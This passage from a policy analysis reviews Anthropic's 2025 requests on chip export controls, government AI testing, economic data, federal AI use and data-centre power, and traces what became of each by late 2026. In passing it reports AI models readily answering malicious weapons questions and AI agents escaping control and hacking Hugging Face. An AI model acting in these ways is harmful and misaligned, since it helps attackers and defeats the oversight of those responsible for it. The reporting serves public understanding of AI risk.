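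Nvidia has argued for selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended limited sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In a 2025 reply to Anthropic, reposted by the anonymous blog Times of Ahmedabad (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson stressed that China has half of the world's AI researchers.

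Amodei accepts that Chinese engineers are very talented and sees this as a reason to deny them chips. He says that selling China chips to help American technology win abroad is like selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Chhabra adds that Beijing's policy is to make other countries depend on China while ending its own dependence on them, so it will never let itself become "addicted" to American chips.

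Even if China did come to depend on American chips, the United States would gain a lead only by cutting off supplies before powerful AI arrived, and China would still have the chips it had already bought. In the invented example, China has enough chips by the middle of 2028, so a ban in 2029 comes too late. Selling now in order to cut China off later works only if the chips already sold become obsolete before powerful AI arrives. This is another reason people who expect powerful AI soon tend to favour controls.

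### What Washington and Beijing did

The Trump administration decided in the spring of 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule's limit on unreviewed orders, which Anthropic wanted to lower, therefore never applied, and the agreements Anthropic proposed no longer had a framework to fit into. Replacing the rule took about eighteen months, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares the decision not to enforce it to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one.

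In the spring of 2025, the government tightened export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, as Anthropic had wanted, and The American Bazaar reported that Nvidia faced losses. By July, the administration had reversed the decision.

The next dispute was about the more powerful H200. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to resist pressure to allow its export. Later that month President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began to consider applications case by case. According to Financial Express, exports to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them. Amodei condemned the policy at Davos that month, as Analytics India Magazine (2026) reported.

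Few of the chips reached mainland China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. By then the obstacle was mainly Beijing, which wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. In August it began to admit some H200s case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

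By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong and had not been cleared to enter the mainland. Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even at the 2025 price of an H100, about $23,500, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth some $14 billion. Nvidia may have sold most of them earlier or not yet counted the sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

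Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

Beijing's decision to turn away chips that its companies wanted fits Amodei's view that China won't let itself become dependent. But Ding could cite the same decision as evidence that controls hasten independence, because Beijing had already learned from several years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers. The decision also weakens the premise that only American controls can keep millions of chips out of China, since in 2026 China's own government kept out most of the chips that Washington had approved.

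Beijing was perhaps able to refuse the H200 because Chinese companies were using better chips elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China.

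In mid-November 2026 the government restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

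In December 2025 Anthropic had urged Congress to close the renting loophole, and it had asked for action again in May 2026. Tencent's president complained that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that the loophole mattered. But the rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over that service.

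The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If powerful AI arrives at the end of March, the latest date in Anthropic's announcement, the rule will have been fully in force for six weeks. If it arrives at the end of 2029, there will have been almost three years for the rule to slow Chinese developers down and for China to build more chips of its own.

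## Government testing, economic data and federal use of AI

Chip controls lose most of their value if powerful AI arrives late. Government testing keeps much more of its value, because a model can be dangerous well before it meets the definition of powerful AI. In March 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, American or foreign, and asked it to

- keep the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that tested models under voluntary agreements with developers;
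- have NIST, the federal standards body that houses the institute, write national security tests together with the military and intelligence agencies;
- give the testers secure computers, in a classified cloud and on government premises;
- hire a team that combines AI expertise with knowledge of national security.

### What a test measures

Biological weapons are the usual example. Textbooks already contain much dangerous biology, so testers need to learn more than what a model knows. They look for "uplift". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains this as the help a model gives users beyond their existing knowledge. In a simple trial, one group of volunteers attempts a harmless stand-in task with an internet connection, and a second group also has the model. If 10 in 100 people succeed without the model and 25 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift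 is 15 percentage points.

Trials with people are slow, so testers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that experts have written and can mark. They keep the questions secret because a model trained on them would score too well. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, announced a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the government's testing centre. Frontier models generally got about half of them right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful purpose.

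Whether a model can give a dangerous answer is separate from whether it will, as two examples Anthropic gave in March 2025 show. Anthropic found in its own tests, and confirmed in exercises with the American and British institutes, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become more able to support aspects of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 did not yet have dangerous abilities, but it answered most questions about biological weapons, even openly malicious ones. Anyone could download R1, so nobody could recall it. A later, more capable model that answered such questions as readily would be a serious problem.

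Governments can do some of this testing better than companies because a realistic weapons test may draw on secret information. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### The argument of March 2025

Anthropic's case for federal testing has four premises:

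1. Existing models already show worrying gains in abilities that matter for biological weapons.
2. Frontier models will advance dramatically over the next two to four years, especially in biology and cybersecurity.
3. If there is evidence that AI poses critical risks to national security, developers should have to test for them.
4. The government can't make that decision until it is able to gather and weigh the evidence.

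The first premise concerns models that people were using in early 2025, so its truth does not depend on whether powerful AI arrives. The second predicts large gains rather than powerful AI itself, and it allows until March 2029, well past the headline date of late 2026 or 2027. The third is vague, since Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Anthropic asked for the capacity to test "powerful AI models", although no model yet met its own definition of powerful AI. It almost certainly meant the request to cover less capable models too, because both of its examples were ordinary models of the day.

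Most of the request is worth carrying out whenever powerful AI arrives. If it came one year later than forecast, nothing in the request would change. If it came three years later, the government would still want to know what the models of 2027, 2028 and 2029 could do. Even a ten-year delay would affect only the secure computers, which the government could then buy more gradually.

A testing centre is also cheap. At $100 million a year, it would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack by more than half a percentage point. The $20 billion figure is invented, but the calculation doesn't include a date for powerful AI.

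### The institute's new names

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the extra job of resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so Anthropic largely got what it had asked for.

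A month later, the White House endorsed CAISI's work in its AI Action Plan, and Anthropic urged the administration to keep investing in the centre. By then Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to a newer model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution against its use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

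### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

Evidence about computer security changed the debate. Anthropic's *Policy* page says that in the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of new security flaws in open-source software, web browsers and the main operating systems. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the company demonstrated the model to members of the House Committee on Homeland Security in May. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now had strategic consequences for whole nations.

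A vulnerability is good evidence because the people who maintain the software can check it themselves. It is weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker could do, since exploiting a flaw takes further work and defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaw. In March 2025 Anthropic had wanted the government to gather the facts and then decide on rules. Instead, a developer found the evidence with its own model and then used it to argue for the rules it wanted.

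On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. Under the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group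 (2026).

This was narrower than what Anthropic had asked for in 2025. The tests cover cyber abilities but not biology. Intelligence and security agencies lead the work, while NIST is only consulted, through the Commerce Secretary. Trump also ruled out using that part of the order to create a mandatory licensing or approval scheme.

The order gives no date for powerful AI. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) bases the case for the order on what models can already do, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks on them. The White House thus acted on observed abilities, as recommended in the third premise of March 2025, but did not make tests compulsory.

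Ten days later the administration went much further, using export control powers to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this meant in practice that Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The institute calls the decision a de facto licensing regime and argues for a law to replace it. The episode weakens the argument that a country without a testing law leaves developers free to release models, because the government could already stop a release, even though it had no settled standard for doing so.

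### Testing with the power to block a release

In June Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should treat frontier models more like aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the models for four risks, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He thought the testers could be a federal agency or private organisations under government inspection.

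The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak. At an average of 40 percent of that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

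A covered developer would have to publish a safety plan, report on its risks every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of enactment, it would also have to begin engaging at least one independent evaluator, who would have access to its best models and publish a review of its risk report.

The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft maker must have a new type certified before it enters service, whereas a developer could release a model unless the agency found a violation. Anthropic lists four possible violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency might then fine the developer, bar further releases or, in extreme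 cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents the framework as a set of options and says lawmakers could begin with a lighter version.

One of the options would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. This protects developers from arbitrary officials, but a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with little to act on. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must always keep the authority to act when private testers fail. That seems right for a danger to the public, provided that a court can review the decision quickly.

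### Whether the stronger request needs the forecast

Amodei justified the stronger request by writing that "now the risks are clearly here", which in June 2026 was truer of some of the four risks than of others.

| Risk | Evidence in June 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Thousands of vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview | Observed |
| Biological weapons | Rising test results and precautionary safeguards since 2025; Amodei thought the risk "may soon follow" | Partly observed, partly forecast |
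| Loss of control of AI systems | Amodei thought serious risks "may not be far behind" | Mostly forecast |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic's internal data on how AI helps to build AI | Partly observed, partly forecast |

If progress had stopped that month, Mythos Preview alone would still have justified compulsory cyber tests, but the case for the rest of the framework would have been weaker. That case depends on forecasts, but they are about particular dangerous abilities, and none requires a model to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of AI agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loss of control was by then also partly an observed risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said the incident underscored the urgency of the government's testing work, according to FedScoop.

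The request therefore depends on AI continuing to improve for a while, but not on powerful AI arriving by 2027. It would be more useful if powerful AI arrived somewhat later, because the law has a long lead time. If Congress passed it at the end of 2027, developers would have until the middle of 2028 to begin engaging evaluators. Amodei's June 2026 forecast window for powerful AI ends at the same time, so by his forecast powerful AI might arrive before the system starts operating. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, the evaluators would have about two years to learn their job first.

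Congress may not act even that quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. Members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, but divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The states' record is discouraging for anyone who wants strict rules, because modest bills that mirror existing industry practice have become law while the most demanding ones have failed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

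### What the government can test in December 2026

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. It estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year.

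The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some observers think the move will bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will alter or withhold awkward results.

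The table compares what Anthropic asked for in March 2025 with what exists.

| Request of March 2025 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute | It survives under another name, without a permanent director |
| National security tests from NIST and the agencies | The NSA leads on cyber; CAISSI has worked with Scale AI on chemistry |
| Classified computing | The June order requires classified cyber tests but provides no money of its own |
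| A mixed team of experts | CAISSI is tiny and has lost staff |

In July, NIST launched a second testing effort, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that their developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The NSA may have considerable capacity of its own, but its work is classified, so outsiders can't judge it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warns against taking AI's results on "institutional faith", but the public has little else to rely on when a centre no longer publishes.

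The centre may get more money. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say how much it would need. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported it. However, Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget would cut funding for NIST and give CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about $707 million less.

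For now the administration relies mainly on the companies. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that began work in October, told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

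A compulsory scheme would need much more capacity than this. Under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced in November, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model before its release, and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If the reviewers had too few staff, compulsory review would do little more than delay releases.

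### Burdens, stale standards and the wrong danger

Compulsory testing can burden a company's rivals more than the company that asks for it, which is one basis for the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic already runs such tests, while a competitor might have to start from scratch. The thresholds protect small companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that few developers would be covered. But the cost would still be noticeable for a developer just above the thresholds. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.02 percent from one that earns $50 billion. Public funding for evaluators, which Anthropic suggests, would reduce the difference.

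The thresholds could also leave out dangerous models. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²³ in 2028, a sixteenth of the threshold. Anthropic expects this problem and wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, perhaps adding a threshold based on ability. That is reasonable, but nobody can apply such a threshold without good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar proposal from OpenAI because most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it depended on didn't exist yet. Anthropic admits there is no mature system of independent evaluators.

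The most serious objection is that early rules may target the wrong danger, as Amodei had feared. The submission mentioned cybersecurity, but its examples were about biology. A law based on those examples would have prepared the government for biological weapons, but the first big shock came a year later from a model that finds flaws in software. The June order requires tests only of cyber abilities, so it may leave the government unprepared for biological threats.

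This objection is much stronger against a fixed list of tests than against a permanent team of testers, who can turn to a new danger when one appears. It is therefore a good argument for funding the March 2025 request before enacting the detailed June 2026 rules. Some of Anthropic's newer proposals are safer still. Stockpiles of respirators and systems for detecting new pathogens also protect people from natural epidemics, so the government would have reason to pay for them even if AI made no further progress.

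### Counting AI's effects on work

Anthropic made modest requests for economic data. It wanted questions about AI use at work and at home added to the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days. It wanted the Annual Business Survey to cover which kinds of AI companies use and for which tasks, in a form researchers can match with O*NET, the government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. It also asked the White House to track how investment in computing power affects growth, and called for a study of how AI might affect the tax base.

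Anthropic already publishes an index that matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, but it covers only Claude users. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that governments have kinds of data that companies lack and could greatly expand their statistics on job losses.

The survey questions are worth asking no matter when powerful AI arrives, and they should start early because statisticians can't ask people in 2030 how they spent a particular day in 2026. If AI changes work suddenly in 2028, two years of earlier data will help researchers separate its effects from those of an ordinary recession. If the change doesn't come until 2038, they will have twelve years of data, and the extra questions will have cost very little.

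However, results from an annual survey can arrive a year or more after the events they describe, which is too late to help people through a sudden wave of layoffs. If powerful AI comes soon, the government will also need faster sources, such as payroll records.

The second half of the request, to prepare for large economic changes, depends more on what happens. Anthropic's later Economic Policy Framework proposes different measures for different levels of disruption. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which makes up some or all of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Tying each measure to observed job losses makes the plan much less dependent on the forecast date being right, but it works only if the government measures those losses well.

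### AI in federal offices

Anthropic's broadest request was to bring AI into every federal task that involves text, images, audio or video, which covers nearly all office work. The company also suggested starting points, such as tax processing and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration, and asked for faster purchasing.

Using today's AI where it already saves money makes sense regardless of when powerful AI arrives. An agency should buy a tool that costs $1 million a year and saves $1.5 million of staff time, but if the tool costs $2 million, the agency should wait for the price to fall. The case for a request as broad as searching through every task in the government depends partly on timing, because the search is easier to justify if AI will soon be able to do most of those tasks. If powerful AI were delayed by ten years, officials would do better to begin with a few large programmes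 and extend the search as the tools improved.

The Action Plan included several of Anthropic's proposals on purchasing and on removing obstacles to federal use. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a shared site for AI tools, in December 2025, and Anthropic says it has provided Claude to all three branches of government. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes the nearest thing to the inventory, a plan by Air Force Materiel Command to spend about six months cataloguing its data, skills and uses of AI. The plan covers only one command, and a list of AI uses is much shorter than a list of all the tasks in which AI might help.

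Moving quickly also creates security risks. An AI agent on a federal network can open files and run programs, so an attacker who takes it over can do the same. Matt Van Epps, a Republican congressman, calls every such agent "a new potential target for adversaries". Under his AI INSIGHT Act, CISA would help agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit each one to the access it needs and shut it off if necessary.

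## Fifty gigawatts of power by 2027

An agency that buys an AI tool too early can cancel it the following year, but a power station takes years to build and then stands for decades. Electricity is also the only one of the six requests to which Anthropic attached both a size and a year. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, and to pursue it in five ways:

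- speed up federal permits and enforce deadlines for them;
- approve transmission lines faster, so that new power plants can reach new data centres;
- work with states and local governments to lighten their permit rules;
- consider spending existing federal funds on energy projects;
- look for federal land where power plants and data centres could stand side by side.

### From five gigawatts to fifty

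Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require networked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. It estimated that the leading developers together would need "tens of additional gigawatts" for training, and that running the finished models would also take substantial power. The company did not say how many developers it had counted or how much power it had allowed for running the models.

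Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gave both figures four months later. A handful of American companies, each training on about 5 GW, would need 20 to 25 GW in total. Many experts expected inference to need at least as much, bringing the total to at least 40 to 50 GW. Training alone would take about twice New York City's peak demand, according to Anthropic's summary of the report.

The March submission is imprecise about timing. Anthropic wrote that the country would need the power "within the next three years", which runs to March 2028, but set the target for 2027. The two dates nearly agree if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, but if it means by the start, the government had only 22 months. Even the later deadline would require adding about 18 GW a year for AI alone, compared with the roughly 40 GW of generating capacity the whole country added in 2024.

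The deadline comes from the projected size of a training cluster. That projection and the forecast of powerful AI both rest on scaling laws. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, has more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to Quartz (2026), which works out to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 5 GW cluster would run about 3.7 million chips, which is consistent with the millions Amodei expects powerful AI to need.

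The forecast of how much electricity companies will want is still separate from the forecast of what the resulting model will be able to do. A company could build the 5 GW cluster and get a disappointing model, or find a better method and reach powerful AI with 2 GW.

In July, Anthropic also reached 50 GW by a method that doesn't assume a date for powerful AI. The RAND Corporation had extrapolated from chip production that AI could need 117 GW worldwide by 2028. The United States accounts for almost half of the electricity that data centres use, so its share would be under 60 GW. Anthropic acknowledged that forecasts of this kind are fragile. A 2023 forecast had put the worldwide figure for 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW.

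### The target moves to 2028

Anthropic changed its figures between March and July 2025, and loosened them again in February 2026, when Anthropic published a pledge on electricity prices.

| Date | Power for one training run | Power for American AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5 GW by 2027 | 50 GW more than existed | 2027 |
| July 2025 | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | At least 50 GW in all | 2028 |
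| February 2026 | "Gigawatts", soon | At least 50 GW | "Over the next several years" |

Anthropic gave no reason for cutting its 2027 figure for the power needed by a training run by more than half. The following January, Amodei was still writing of powerful AI in about 2027, so the company treated the date for powerful AI as separable from the date for that level of power.

The July report also explains why the original target was out of reach. A very large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, and most permits are needed before construction starts. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten on average. Domestic manufacturers can take about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers. A power company that applied to connect a new plant on the day Anthropic sent its submission could therefore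 expect a connection between 2029 and 2031.

Anthropic wanted to cut the wait for a grid connection to two or three years, at least for the largest training sites, and thought the executive branch could do most of this without new laws. Its main proposal was to build on federal land, where developers need no state or county zoning permit. Projects there must pass a federal environmental review instead, which can also take years, but the government controls that review and can do part of it in advance by studying the general effects of data centres once and reusing the results for each site. The Department of Energy could approve certain power lines in place of state regulators. As a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to make utilities connect particular sites.

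### What the industry had built by late 2026

Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW in September 2026, less than a fifth of the 5 GW that Anthropic had projected for 2027. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that the industry's yearly construction was tripling. If the largest site also tripled every year, it would reach 2 GW in May 2027 and 5 GW in March 2028. On that assumption, the July schedule looks about right and the March schedule about a year too early. A developer might spread one training run over several sites, so the size of the largest site is only a rough guide to the power a run could use.

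Amodei estimated that the whole industry would add 10 to 15 GW of computing capacity in 2026, 30 to 40 GW in 2027 and perhaps 100 GW in 2028. He worked these figures out in his head and did not give a separate estimate for the United States. If half of the new capacity is American, the United States would add 20 to 28 GW over 2026 and 2027. One of the outside forecasts that Anthropic cited implies an American share of 70 percent, which would raise that total to 28 to 39 GW. With either share, the United States would fall short of 50 GW at the end of 2027 and pass it during 2028.

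Connecting to the grid remains difficult. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Data-centre connections were paused in Texas that August. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic listed permits, lawsuits and supply-chain disruptions among the things that could delay power for its own sites, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports.

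### When the power would be wasted

Whether anyone uses 50 GW depends on the demand for computing, which may be high or low whenever powerful AI arrives.

| | Demand for computing is high | Demand for computing is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful AI by the end of 2027** | AI companies use all the power | Much of the power is idle, though the forecast was right |
| **Powerful AI much later** | Ordinary AI products and larger training runs use the power | Much of the power is idle |

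All the waste is in the right-hand column. Demand could be low despite an early arrival if a new method let powerful AI run on far fewer chips, or if hospitals and banks took years to adopt it. Demand could also be high despite a late arrival, as seemed to be the case in 2026. No system met the definition of powerful AI that year, yet Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

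The date still matters indirectly, because whatever delayed powerful AI would probably also reduce demand for power. Suppose an official gives the top row of the table chances of 35 and 5 percent, and the bottom row 30 and 30. Her overall chance of waste is 35 percent, which rises to 50 percent if she learns that powerful AI will come late and falls to 12.5 percent if she learns that it will come early. The request therefore depends on the date, but less than the chip controls do, because there is a good chance that the industry will want the power even if powerful AI comes late.

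Anthropic also warned that if there were too little power, American developers might postpone research or move it abroad, where authoritarian governments were offering cheap energy and could later steal the models or cut off the supply. The US government could partly prevent such a move, because the chips would have to go abroad too and it can refuse to license their export, as Anthropic urged in the same document. If it did refuse, a power shortage would mainly delay research.

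### Why Anthropic did not buy more

Patel asked Amodei about Anthropic's caution. He argued that if a country of geniuses was one to three years away and worth trillions of dollars, Anthropic should want the biggest data centre it could get.

Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in revenue. He said it might take one or two years, possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He pointed out that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone even after scientists had developed them. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company has to order them before it knows its revenue.

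In his example, Anthropic entered 2026 earning about $10 billion a year, and its revenue had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, it would be earning $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and could order $1 trillion of computing power a year from then on, or $5 trillion over five years. The table shows how such an order would turn out.

| Growth in revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall |
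|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

According to Amodei, even the scenario in the second row would bankrupt Anthropic, and "no hedge on earth" could prevent it. He said the company would also go bankrupt if it bought trillions of dollars' worth of computing for the middle of 2027 and the geniuses did not arrive until the middle of 2028.

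Patel objected that a competitor who spent a trillion dollars would win. Amodei thought the gain over spending $300 billion was small compared with the risk of ruin. His hypothetical scaling figures support him, since a tenfold increase adds 20 points and the increase from $300 billion to $1 trillion, a little over threefold, would add about 10. Patel then suggested that such caution made sense for someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei said he didn't think that, and that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030.

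### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

Anthropic's spending was cautious only by the standards of its industry. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of American data centres, beginning in Texas and New York (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had far less computing power than OpenAI, though probably still the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips.

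Several of its deals come with a figure in gigawatts:

- **Google, October 2025.** Up to a million chips, with well over 1 GW due in 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025).
- **Google and Broadcom, April 2026.** Capacity from 2027 that Anthropic (2026) put at "multiple gigawatts" and the trade publication Capacity at five.
- **Amazon.** Up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, Capacity reports.
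- **SpaceX, May 2026.** All 300 megawatts of Colossus 1.

By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure and much of it after 2030, even though Amodei had called in September for slower progress in AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, which nearly covers that amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. After the first year that averages about $117 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by some 70 percent to match it, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could reach that revenue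 without powerful AI in 2027 or even in 2029.

The company has other protections too. As of early November, about $213.8 billion of the total was conditional or in contracts that can be ended, and Anthropic can leave its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from March, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom has promised lenders up to about $43 billion if Anthropic fails to pay for leased equipment. Most of the rest is firm. In September, Anthropic had to pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion plan disclosed at that point, whether or not it used the capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

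In 2026 Anthropic turned out to have bought too little computing power. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have brought its annual revenue rate to about $42 billion by mid-August, but the actual rate was $68 billion. To serve its customers, the company bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts at much higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that purchase to the quarter's loss. But quarterly growth had also slowed to 47 percent. At that pace, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would bankrupt a company that had ordered enough computing power for tenfold growth.

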